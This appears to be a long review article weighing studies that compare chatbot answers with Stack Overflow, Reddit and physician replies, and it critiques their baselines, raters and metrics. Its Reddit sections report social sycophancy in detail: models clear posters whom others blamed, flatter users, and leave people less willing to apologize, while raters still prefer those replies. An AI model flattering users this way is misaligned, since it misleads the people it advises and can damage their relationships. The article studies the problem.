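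The labels probably don't explain most of the difference. In the medical experiments, an AI label typically lowered ratings by a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale, while here the models' answers were redundant about 15 times as often as the human ones. The engineers also preferred the models' answers for readability despite the labels. But the labels could have affected the exact percentages. The researchers could have avoided this by collecting the other ratings first and identifying the accepted answer only for the question about coverage.

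Most questions had only one rater. A second annotator relabeled a subset, and the two agreed on 91.5% of judgements (kappa = 0.84). These figures are averages over all four qualities, so agreement on any one could be lower. The researchers acknowledge that single ratings leave more uncertainty about readability and coverage than about redundancy and verbosity, and suggest that senior engineers might judge differently which content is essential and which is redundant.

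### Covering the accepted answer

The engineers also judged how much of the accepted answer's core appeared in the model's answer. The model covered all of it in 50.7% of cases, part of it in 41.3% and none of it in 7.7%. They could not judge one question (0.3%).

Coverage, like Kabir and colleagues' measure of consistency, does not measure correctness. A model that gives the accepted fix along with two faulty ones covers all of the accepted answer. The researchers caution that the gap in coverage is not a direct measure of errors, but their abstract states that the models "supply correct content", although they did not check whether it was correct. They ran neither the human code nor the models' code, because many answers were fragments or explanations that could not be tested by themselves.

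Other evidence suggests that many answers other than the accepted one are still useful. In *How Close Is ChatGPT to Developer Judgment?*, Reis, Maia and Dantas gave GPT-4.1 five human answers to each of 776 Java questions and asked it to pick the most accurate. It picked the accepted answer 56% of the time, against 20% by chance. Two of the researchers read the 343 picks that were not the accepted answer and rated 235 of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well they addressed the question. A score of 4 allowed for a few adjustments, so not all of these were complete solutions. In 107 of the 343 cases, the answer GPT-4.1 picked was posted after the asker had accepted another.

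The accepted answer may also be out of date. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that 58.4% of the obsolete answers it examined were probably obsolete when first posted, and that users had updated only 20.5%. A model that recommends a newer method instead of an obsolete one may lose marks for coverage.

The models may have seen the accepted answers in training, which could have the opposite effect. All the hardware questions came from a copy of Stack Overflow older than the models. GPT-4.1 had clearly seen some of the Java threads. In an early version of the Java experiment, the prompt labelled the five answers with their real Stack Overflow ID numbers, and for 96 of the 776 questions the model returned the ID of another answer from the same thread that was not in the prompt.

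A model can match a human answer without working out the solution. Alebachew and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on questions about Java software projects and scored their answers against the accepted ones. The models' accuracy was about 58%, rising to about 64% when they could look up how the parts of the project fitted together, but many of the high scores came from answers that repeated Stack Overflow word for word. The models tested on hardware-design questions may have had the same advantage, yet they fully covered the accepted answer only about half the time.

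### When alternatives help

Whether a list of alternatives is useful depends partly on whether the asker can reply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's most likely diagnosis is right 60% of the time, its second 20% and its third 10%. Someone who gets only one answer and can't reply has a 60% chance of receiving the right fix from one suggestion and a 90% chance from all three.

Someone who can reply could try one suggestion at a time and ask for another only if it failed. With up to three attempts, they have the same 90% chance of success but read only 1.6 suggestions on average (1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2). Chatbot users can usually reply, so a long list often wastes their time, particularly if each suggestion takes a while to test.

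Even when the engineer can reply, alternatives can help if the best choice depends on something the post leaves out, such as which design software the engineer uses. The answer should then explain when each option applies, or the model could ask for the missing detail. Four versions of the same fix do not help, because they will all fail if the diagnosis is wrong.

Forum readers often get alternatives too, but from different people. *Essential Sentences for Navigating Stack Overflow Answers* (2019) reports that 37% of Stack Overflow questions had more than one answer, and that threads with many or long answers often discussed alternatives. A study that uses only the accepted answer as its human baseline leaves these out, so the engineers compared a model's whole list of suggestions with one reply from a thread that might have offered several. Forum readers can use the accepted mark and the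 votes to decide where to start, while a chatbot's list may give no such guidance.

### Trimming the answers

The researchers also built a system to reduce over-answering. It uses the same models in several roles:

1. A model identifies the type of question, what the asker wants and what needs checking, such as whether the code can be turned into a circuit. It then writes a draft.
2. The system separates the draft's core answers from everything else, such as background and summaries.
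3. Models acting as a proposer, a challenger and a reflector debate the core answers. They remove any that are wrong or that only repackage a stronger one. If they still disagree after three rounds, the reflector decides.
4. Another model keeps, shortens or deletes each piece of the remaining text. It keeps notes on the design for generation questions and discussion of trade-offs for optimization questions, but deletes restatements of the question and closing summaries.

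A model then scored the original and trimmed answers from 1 to 5.

| Average per answer | Original | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of core answers | 4.00 | 2.51 |
| Quality of the core answers | 3.71 | 4.67 |
| Quality of the other text | 3.72 | 4.23 |

The text outside the core also became 31% shorter. It shrank most for conceptual questions, by 39% to 57% depending on the model, and by only 11% to 23% for generation questions, where much of the explanation supports the code.

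Fewer core answers did not always mean higher scores. GPT-5.4 gave the most core answers, averaging 5.52 before trimming and 3.63 after, and had the highest core quality both times. Even its trimmed average was higher than Gemini 3.1's average before trimming (3.24). The models answered different questions, so this is weak evidence against treating the number of answers as a measure of quality.

One of the paper's examples shows why the count is hard to interpret. Someone asked about VHDL code that would not compile. The draft contained three core answers: a fix for two names that did not match, a diagnosis of signals with different widths, and a corrected version of the code. The first two addressed separate faults, so the asker needed both instead of choosing one. The debate removed the corrected code because that answer only combined the other two. The judge gave the trimmed core 5 out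 of 5, but a beginner might have found the corrected code the easiest part to use.

The quality scores also need some caution because a model assigned them. On 40 answers, its scores closely matched human annotators' scores, with rank correlations of about 0.94 for the core and 0.95 for the rest. But the researchers acknowledge that such a judge may favor a style like its own and concise, well-organized answers, which the system is designed to produce. They did not repeat the engineers' study with the trimmed answers, so it is unclear whether engineers would find them less redundant or still prefer them for readability.

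### Did trimming remove the right things?

To check this, the researchers compared the core answers with the accepted ones, using two measures:

coverage = shared core content / core content of the accepted answer

purity = shared core content / core content of the model's answer

For example, if the accepted answer has one fix and the model gives that fix plus three others, coverage is 100% and purity is 25%. Removing the three extra fixes raises purity to 100% and leaves coverage unchanged.

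| | Coverage: original / trimmed | Purity: original / trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 43.2% / 48.1% | 50.0% / 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 56.5% / 59.4% | 61.9% / 65.5% |

The researchers conclude that pruning brought the answers closer to the human expert's. Pruning could explain the rise in purity but not the rise in coverage, because deleting content can't add what was missing. The extra coverage may come from the new draft in the system's first step, or from inconsistent matching of the answers' content.

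They also found that 97% to 99% of the deleted background and other extra text was absent from the accepted answer, and took this as evidence that the text was not essential. But the accepted answers were seldom verbose, so most of what a chatbot adds will be absent from them whether or not it is useful. For example, if the human expert had not thought to mention a side effect, deleting the chatbot's warning about it would count as correct.

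The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, a prompt telling the model to leave out redundant material but preserve different solutions. Coverage was 37.5% for Qwen3.5 and 54.3% for DeepSeek-V4, lower than for both the original and the trimmed answers, so the prompt seems to have removed some useful content. The published comparison gives only coverage and purity, not how much shorter the answers became. A user who mainly wants a brief reply might still find the prompt good enough.

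### Comparisons that run the code

Forum posts often leave out something a program needs to run. *From Discussion to Execution* (Ayon, Wardat and Ahmed, 2026) gives the example of a Stack Overflow question about counting words in a table of 12 million rows. The accepted answer replaces a slow command with a faster one, but the thread includes no sample data and does not list the software needed to run the code.

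The researchers built a system that fills such gaps. One model writes two programs, one that reproduces the fault and one that applies the human fix, inventing data where necessary. A second model checks both programs against the thread. On 203 Stack Overflow posts, the version using Qwen 2.5 produced a runnable faulty program 60% of the time and a runnable corrected one 52% of the time. A failure does not mean the human answer was wrong, since the model may have rebuilt the program badly. The project also produced 176 pairs of faulty and corrected programs that two experts checked. Researchers could use these to test a chatbot's fix and the human one on the same data.

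*CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whole conversations instead of single replies. The researchers collected 3,286 questions from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss software projects. A model playing the asker could reply up to ten times, while the model under test could read the project's files and run commands. A judge model then checked whether the answer met conditions taken from the original discussion, so a solution that differed from the original one could pass if it gave the asker what they wanted. The researchers had a working copy of the software for only 238 questions, and for those the solution also had to run.

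The best of six models, GPT-4.1 mini, solved 29% of 350 questions about popular projects and 16% of 194 questions about projects created after November 2024. Kim and colleagues contrast these rates with the 70% to 83% that models achieve on Stack Overflow-style questions. Successful conversations averaged between 2.2 and 3.9 turns, depending on the model and the age of the projects, so judging only the first reply would probably have missed some successes.

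These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show what the models in the hardware study could do. The low scores on newer projects may also be due more to unfamiliar software than to difficult questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11% of the questions about the newer projects, but 74% in a test with 50 artificial projects that had fuller documentation and used software versions from before the model's training ended.

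## Everyday advice and moral verdicts on Reddit

Researchers have compared chatbots with Reddit users on questions such as how to stop wasting every evening or who was wrong in a family quarrel, where answers can't be tested the way a program can. Raters preferred chatbots' advice on self-discipline to the most popular human comments. But chatbots also told many people they had done nothing wrong when other Reddit users had decided they were in the wrong.

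### Competing with the top comment

*When AI Gives Advice* uses questions from r/getdisciplined, a subreddit with more than two million members who want to build better habits. The researchers collected the top 1,000 posts tagged "Need Advice" from April 2022 to April 2024. They removed posts about crises or self-harm and those without usable comments, then drew 50 of the remaining 300 at random. The human baselines for each post were its top-voted comment and its 90th-percentile comment.

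A top-voted comment should be harder to beat than a single volunteer's reply, such as the first physician replies that Ayers and colleagues used, because voters have already preferred it to the other comments in the thread. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot's answer is always better than 80% of the comments people write. It then beats one randomly chosen comment 80% of the time. If ten people comment and voters always choose the best comment, the chatbot wins only when its answer is better than all ten, which happens about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

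Real votes are less reliable than that. If the top-voted comment is the best one half the time and a random one otherwise, the chatbot wins about 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.80). Votes on advice forums do seem to partly reflect quality. The raters in this study thought the top-voted comments were better than the 90th-percentile ones, and Takizawa, Abedin and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Reddit Users Giving Evidence-Based Advice?* that highly ranked advice on r/mentalhealth often matched evidence-based guidance.

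### Ratings and rankings

In August 2025, the researchers gave each post to GPT-4o and GPT-5, with instructions to write a short, conversational Reddit comment without bullet points. GPT-4o did not always follow these instructions. In reply to a 31-year-old with no job and no real friends, it wrote five numbered tips with bold headings. The top-voted comment was a single sentence suggesting that he become a fitness instructor.

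The 161 raters each read two posts with all four replies, unlabeled and in random order. They rated each reply from 1 to 7 for five good qualities, such as clarity and likely effectiveness. A sixth question measured sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with the asker even when that makes the guidance less objective. The raters then ranked the four replies twice, first for overall effectiveness and then for long-term benefit.

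Raters scored GPT-4o and GPT-5 higher than both human comments on the five good qualities, and also ranked the two models above them. The models' lead widened when raters thought about long-term benefit. Raters found GPT-4o more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5, but slightly better on everything else.

The researchers concluded that progress on general benchmarks does not automatically produce better advice, but their evidence is thin. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were almost level in the overall ranking, and GPT-4o's lead in the long-term ranking was not statistically significant. The researchers also ran GPT-5 on its "low verbosity" setting, so GPT-4o may have scored better partly because it wrote more.

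At the end, raters marked the replies they thought an AI had written. They suspected the models' replies far more often than the human ones, and GPT-4o's more often than GPT-5's, but they also suspected about one in five human comments. Many raters therefore preferred replies that they could recognize as a chatbot's. Nobody had mentioned AI to them until then, so the ratings don't show how they would have judged replies labeled as AI.

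Some of the 50 threads may have been in the models' training data. To check whether this mattered, three of the researchers rated replies to 20 posts from November 2025, long after GPT-4o's training data ended.

| Average rating out of 7 | GPT-4o | Top-voted comment | 90th-percentile comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to be effective | 5.98 | 4.73 | 4.07 |
| Clear and thorough | 6.35 | 4.62 | 3.70 |
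| Supportive and respectful | 6.57 | 5.03 | 4.37 |
| Tailored to the person | 5.92 | 5.00 | 4.20 |
| Would seek advice from this source again | 6.33 | 4.67 | 3.80 |
| More focused on pleasing than on objective guidance | 5.03 | 3.45 | 3.28 |

Overlap with GPT-4o's training data can't explain its lead on these posts, but the three raters had a stake in the result and could probably recognize the model's style.

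The sycophancy result in the last row deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. The discussion lists sycophancy among six qualities on which the models scored higher, but a high score for sycophancy is a fault. GPT-4o scored 1.58 points higher on it than the top-voted comments, almost as large a gap as its lead for clarity (1.73). On average, the raters leaned toward agreeing that GPT-4o's replies put pleasing the person first, yet they were keen to ask the same source again.

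### Expert raters and predicted benefits

The researchers call their 161 raters experts but acknowledge that they "may not technically be". The raters were workers on Prolific, a site for paid online studies, who earned $8 an hour and said they had jobs such as teacher, therapist, personal trainer, career coach or human resources officer. Teachers and recruiters often give advice but may not know which advice changes people's habits, and the researchers did not test whether these raters knew. The ratings are better described as the opinions of people with some experience of advising others.

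The ranking for long-term benefit is also only a prediction. The researchers asked raters to consider motivation, but told them to imagine the person following the advice "consistently over the next few months". People post on r/getdisciplined because they struggle to do things consistently, so this instruction ignores much of their problem. A one-line suggestion that someone follows could help them more than a five-part plan they soon abandon.

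In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Their well-being was no better than the control group's by then, and it had been slightly worse right after the conversation.

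People who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who ignored it. But the same was true in the hobby group, where 60% said they had followed some suggestion. People who are ready to make a change may both follow advice and feel better later, whatever the advice was. The trial had no group that received human advice, so it can't show whether GPT-4o's advice helped more or less than a Reddit comment would have. It does show that people can find advice convincing enough to act on without gaining much from it.

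### Human comments polished by a model

The first group of raters had also suggested one change to each reply. In a second study, *When AI Gives Advice* used GPT-5 to edit the top-voted comments and GPT-4o's replies for 25 of the posts. GPT-5 edited each text twice, once by looking for gaps on its own and once by following the raters' suggestions. Another 49 raters then compared the four edited versions.

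Human comments that GPT-5 had edited on its own ranked first for overall effectiveness but third for long-term benefit, where GPT-4o's replies edited in the same way ranked first. Human comments edited according to the raters' suggestions ranked last on both measures, although this kind of editing made GPT-4o's replies seem less sycophantic.

Length may explain much of this. The original human comments averaged 113 words, compared with 317 for the versions that GPT-5 edited on its own and 120 for those edited according to suggestions. GPT-5 had instructions to make minimal changes, but it expanded the 22-word suggestion about becoming a fitness instructor to about 150 words, adding first-aid training, a weekly checklist and a crisis line. That is closer to writing a new answer based on a human idea than to editing the original. The study therefore can't separate the effect of clearer wording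 from that of extra advice.

It also didn't compare the edited comments directly with the originals. The paper shows the first study's ratings for comparison, but those came from different raters who had seen different alternatives. Still, editing human comments had one clear advantage over editing GPT-4o's replies, because raters less often thought an AI had written the result.

### When the crowd decides who was wrong

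On r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with a verdict, usually "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole", and vote on one another's replies. In one case, someone found no bins in a park and left their bags of trash hanging on a tree branch. The human reply blamed the poster, explaining that visitors are expected to take their trash home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o answered "Not the Asshole" and praised the poster's intention to clean up.

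In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 whose top comment did not, and asked eight models to give only a verdict on each post.

| | Cleared a poster the crowd blamed | Blamed a poster the crowd cleared | Agreed with the crowd overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 15% | 70% |
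| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 21% | 57% |
| Average of all eight | 44% | 25% | 66% |

On average, the models were much more likely to clear a poster the crowd had blamed than to blame one it had cleared. Even when they could answer at length, they cleared 40% of those the crowd had blamed.

A model that blamed everyone would score a perfect 0% in the first column. Gemini seems the least sycophantic by that measure, but it also blamed nearly half of the people the crowd had cleared. The same problem affects attempts to make models more critical. When the researchers added a request for direct advice "even if critical", Llama 4 Scout cleared 8% of the posters the crowd had blamed, down from 34%. But it also blamed 77% of those the crowd had cleared, up from 38%, and agreed with the crowd less often overall.

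Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts on which the crowd had blamed the poster. Among the models' replies that clearly approved or disapproved of the poster's actions, 51% approved, compared with 0% for the crowd.

That 0% results from how the researchers chose the posts and doesn't measure how individual Reddit users behave. If 30% of the people commenting on a post had sided with the poster, the crowd's verdict would still count as 0%. The study thus compares a single chatbot answer with a collective decision, much as the r/getdisciplined comparison is with the best of many comments. The gap of 51 percentage points probably overstates how much more lenient a model is than one ordinary commenter.

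According to the paper's headline, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure appears to be the average of three percentage-point gaps: 48 for general advice questions, 51 for the Reddit posts, and 47 for statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature. On the general questions, human advisers also endorsed the asker's action fairly often, in 39% of cases.

Researchers usually send these questions to a model through its programming interface, but most people use a chat website or app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared models' responses to the same r/AmITheAsshole posts through both routes and found that how often the models were sycophantic differed. The published rates may therefore not match what chat users see.

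### Agreement and willingness to apologize

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how being agreed with affected them. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four r/AmITheAsshole conflicts where the crowd had blamed the poster. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the poster's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

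Afterward, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

| Effect of an approving reply, compared with a disapproving one | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | Imagined conflict, human or AI label | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

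Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a disapproving reply and 50% after an approving one. The effects on their judgment were about the same whether the reply was warm or neutral, and whether it was labeled as written by a person or an AI. However, as in the medical experiments with labels, people rated the reply lower and trusted it less when they thought it came from an AI.

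These experiments compare approval with disapproval rather than with no advice, so some of the difference could come from critical replies making people more willing to apologize. The harm from approval would then be smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

The live chat is closest to ordinary use, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned people to the approving or disapproving model, regardless of who had been at fault. Someone who had been treated badly might have had good reason not to apologize, and then the approving model would have given the better answer. The experiment shows that a short conversation can change how people judge their own behavior, but not how often the change was a mistake. It also measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up with anyone.

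### Why people can prefer worse advice

Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones. They also trusted the approving model more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In the imagined conflicts, at least, the approving replies disagreed with the crowd and made participants less willing to put things right.

For example, suppose someone skips their sister's birthday dinner after a bad week at work and asks whether the sister is overreacting. One reply says that the poster needed to look after themselves and that a caring sister would understand. Another says that the sister had probably looked forward to the dinner and that the poster should call her tonight. The first reply is pleasant to read, and nothing in the question contradicts it, because the sister isn't there to give her side. The harm appears weeks later,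 when the sister stops inviting them, long after the reply has been rated.

Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Participants still often called the approving model "objective" or "fair". Stanford's account of the study (2026) suggests that people may not notice the flattery because models rarely say outright that the user is right. For example, when a user asked about having pretended for two years that they were unemployed to a girlfriend, the model replied that the behavior, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

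Raters in a forum comparison have less at stake, since they are judging a stranger's problem. But they read only one side of the story and rate the advice before its outcome is known. The ratings of GPT-4o's advice on r/getdisciplined suggest that even raters who notice an effort to please may not rate the reply lower for it.

Such preferences can also shape the models, because developers train them on people's choices between answers. In three collections of such choices, Cheng and colleagues found 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred replies were more emotionally validating and less direct than the rejected ones, but no more likely to accept the asker's assumptions. In a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of this kind of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026)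 used the same Reddit posts to score models at successive stages of training and argues against blaming the preferences, so the cause is still in dispute.

### A crowd's verdict is not moral truth

A chatbot that disagrees with r/AmITheAsshole may be flattering the poster, or its answer may reflect a more forgiving view of the conflict, possibly a better one. Reddit users don't represent the general public, and they judge strangers from a single account. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's verdicts are not "definitive ground truth". Earlier research found that the forum clears a disproportionate share of posters, while some critics consider it too harsh. The *Science* study found similar results when paid online workers supplied the verdicts, so the finding doesn't depend on Reddit users alone, but the workers' verdicts don't establish what is morally right either.

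In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for sycophancy without assuming that the crowd was right. They took 1,591 posts in which the crowd had cleared the poster, had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's side, and asked the models to judge both versions. A model with any consistent moral standards should not clear both people if one of them was at fault. On average, the 11 models cleared both in 48% of pairs.

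This is better evidence of sycophancy than disagreement with the crowd is, because it compares a model's two judgments of the same conflict. But the models could only answer "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole". A model that judged neither person at fault would have had to clear both, although r/AmITheAsshole has a verdict for such cases, "No Assholes Here". GPT-4o may also have made some of the wrongdoers more sympathetic when it retold their stories, which would give a model a fair reason to change its verdict.

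The rate also depends on the model. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, repeated the test with DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before answering, and found it less likely to side with both people. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well behave differently.

Some of the models' mistakes followed a pattern that would be hard to justify by a different moral outlook. Cheng and colleagues found that, among posters the crowd had blamed, models were more likely to excuse those who mentioned a husband or boyfriend than those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend. The crowd's verdicts also favored posters who mentioned a husband or boyfriend, though less strongly, so agreeing with the crowd more often would not make a model's judgments fair.

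The right comparison also depends on what the person wants from a chatbot. In a reply to Meng's letter, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. Someone who asks r/AmITheAsshole for a verdict has invited criticism from strangers, but a person describing the same quarrel to a chatbot may want either a verdict or only help writing to the other person.

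## What the studies share and what can distort them

The table lists nine of the main comparisons. Eight used public forums. The ninth, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, used a hospital's drug information service and provides a contrast.

| Study | Questions | Human baseline | Model | Raters | Blinding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | ELI5 questions from Reddit | Top-voted answer | WebGPT, based on GPT-3 | Paid contractors | Source hidden, styles differed | Raters preferred WebGPT 69% of the time |
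| Ayers and colleagues | 195 from r/AskDocs | First physician reply | GPT-3.5 | 5 clinicians, all coauthors | Source hidden, no reported test of whether raters could tell | Raters preferred the chatbot 79% of the time |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 200 from the Eye Care Forum | First ophthalmologist's answer | GPT-3.5 | 8 ophthalmologists, all coauthors | Raters identified the source 61% of the time | No significant difference in error or harm |
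| Chen and colleagues | 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs | Verified physician's reply | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude | 6 specialists, all coauthors | Source hidden | Chatbots scored higher, mostly for empathy |
| Kabir and colleagues | 517 from Stack Overflow | Accepted answer | GPT-3.5 | Researchers for errors, 12 programmers for preference | Programmers identified the chatbot 81% of the time | 52% of chatbot answers had errors; programmers preferred the chatbot 35% of the time |
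| *When AI Gives Advice* | 50 from r/getdisciplined | Top-voted and 90th-percentile comments | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 161 online workers | Source hidden, but raters often suspected the models | Models ranked above both human comments |
| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | 70 from hospital clinicians | Answers approved by a senior physician | GPT-3.5 | 3 doctors, all coauthors | Raters identified the chatbot 99% to 100% of the time | Raters preferred the physicians 97% to 100% of the time |
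| *When LLMs Over-Answer* | 363 from Stack Overflow | Accepted answer | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.5 | 19 engineers | Source shown | 66% of model answers were redundant; engineers preferred the models for readability 58% of the time |
| *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* | 50 from r/AskDocs | Most upvoted physician reply | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 doctors, all investigators on the study | Model names hidden, formatting kept | Chatbots scored higher in nine of ten domains |

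Averaging many studies reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. Several of the biases here favor the chatbot, while others favor the human answers or change direction depending on what the researchers conclude from the result.

### Questions that someone answered

Studies that require a human answer leave out many questions. Nie, Liu and colleagues (*UQ*, 2025) found about three million unanswered questions on 80 Stack Exchange sites.

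Suppose, with invented numbers, that people post 100 questions and volunteers answer 60 of them. The volunteers' answers solve the problem for 80% of those 60 people, and a chatbot's answers would solve it for 70%. A study of only the answered questions would find that the volunteers did better. But if the chatbot could also solve 40% of the other 40 questions, it would help 58 people (42 + 16), while the volunteers helped 48.

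In this example, leaving out unanswered questions overstates how useful the forum is to people deciding where to ask. It also overstates the chatbot's accuracy, which is 70% on the answered questions and 58% on all of them. Questions can go unanswered because they are difficult or unclear, so chatbots may well do worse on them too.

Researchers could avoid both errors by choosing questions as people post them, before anyone knows which will get a reply. They would then count the lack of a reply within a few days as a result for the forum.

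### Volunteers' replies and professional skill

Volunteers' replies are a fair baseline for what people get from a forum, but using them to judge doctors' skill biases the comparison toward the chatbot.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares ChatGPT with a stronger human baseline. At Hannover Medical School in Germany, physicians and pharmacists research other clinicians' questions about drug treatment, and a senior physician approves every answer. The researchers estimated that an answer usually took 30 to 120 minutes. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, 70 consecutive questions from June to October 2023, 68 of them about specific patients. Three doctors then checked both sets of answers for factual errors.

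| Rater's experience | Physicians' answers with errors | ChatGPT's answers with errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 of 70 (5.7%) | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | 8.0 |
| 4 years | 5 of 70 (7.1%) | 23 of 70 (32.9%) | 4.6 |
| 23 years | 12 of 70 (17.1%) | 39 of 70 (55.7%) | 3.3 |

The ratio of 8.0 is imprecise because it depends on only four physician answers. The raters also sometimes counted missing information as an error, which helps explain why the physicians' rates were so high.

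Some of ChatGPT's errors were basic. It described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The physicians' most serious errors were omissions, such as not mentioning that two drugs together raised the risk of bleeding. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT's errors were generally much more serious than the physicians', but one investigator selected the physicians' worst errors and another selected ChatGPT's, so nobody applied a single standard to both.

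Raters preferred the physicians' answers, which had a median length of 77 words, compared with 186 for ChatGPT's. Raters may often favor longer answers, but here they almost always chose the shorter one.

### A stronger baseline or harder questions?

The Hannover study used different human answers and different questions from Ayers and colleagues' Reddit study. Both studies used GPT-3.5 and the same five-point quality scale, so comparing their scores gives a rough idea of how much each difference mattered.

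| Quality score | GPT-3.5 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit (mean) | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Hannover (median, the same for all three raters) | 2 | 5 |

ChatGPT's score fell by about two points and the physicians' rose by a little under two. A change in the human baseline alone would have raised the physicians' score but left ChatGPT's about the same. The questions probably explain much of ChatGPT's fall. They were complex, and the researchers entered them in German with unexplained abbreviations, although most of ChatGPT's training text was in English. The physicians scored higher despite the harder questions, which suggests that expertise, time and checking made a real difference.

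This is only an estimate, because it compares means with medians and uses scores from different raters. Seeing an excellent answer beside ChatGPT's may also have made the raters harsher, which would explain part of the drop in ChatGPT's scores.

A Danish study, *ChatGPT versus physician-derived answers to drug-related questions* (Helgestad and colleagues, 2025), had a similar baseline but simpler questions. Its 49 questions came from a regional advisory service where a senior physician also approved the answers. The researchers cut the clinical context to a minimum and translated the questions into English. They rated 80% of GPT-3.5's answers and 98% of GPT-4's as satisfactory or better, and none as dangerous.

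The abstract wrongly calls these answers "better or equal" to the physicians'. "Satisfactory" was a step below "equal" on the study's scale and meant that an answer was imprecise or lacked minor details. Helgestad and colleagues considered GPT-3.5's answer more valuable or accurate than the service's in only three cases, so the physicians did better overall. The Danish raters also knew which answers came from ChatGPT. Even so, GPT-3.5 seems to have done much better against a similar baseline than it did in Hannover, which supports the view that the questions mattered.

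Newer models can beat a strong human baseline on hard questions. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test of clinical tasks, gives extra weight to the hardest conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0.

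Other models' scores on the same test show how much the choice of model matters when the questions and human baseline stay the same. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 outside the clinicians' version, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for Grok 4.2. Depending on which of these models it tested, a study could have found that doctors did better or about the same. OpenAI built the test, which may favor the kind of answer its own models give.

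### Only one reply

In most of these studies, raters judged a single reply from each source, which penalizes anyone who asks for details before answering. For example, someone might write that a new blood pressure pill makes them dizzy, and a physician might reply, "Which pill, what dose, and does it happen when you stand up?" That may be the best reply, but a rater would score it low on completeness because it doesn't answer the question. A chatbot reply that lists six causes of dizziness would score higher, even though it doesn't identify which one applies.

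In medicine, this bias probably favors chatbots, because physicians are more likely than chatbots to start by asking questions. In programming, it can work against chatbots, since a follow-up message may fix a faulty first answer.

Replaying a real conversation doesn't solve the problem. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the messages that cancer patients had sent their oncologists, in order but without the oncologists' replies. If an oncologist had asked when the pain started and the patient wrote "Since Tuesday", GPT-4 would have received that answer without having asked or seen the question.

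A better test lets the asker respond to what the chatbot or physician writes. If real askers aren't available, an actor or another model can play the asker and reveal certain facts only when asked. Kim and colleagues did something similar with software questions. Raters can then judge the final advice, and researchers can count how many messages it took to reach it.

### Old threads and new answers

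Overlap between the forum posts and the chatbot's training data usually favors the chatbot, which may repeat a human solution that it could not have worked out on its own. The advantage is greatest when the score depends on matching the human answer.

Using questions posted after the model's training ended prevents this overlap. But many chatbots can now search the web and might find the thread while answering. Researchers can turn off web search or block the forum, as Nakano and colleagues did for WebGPT.

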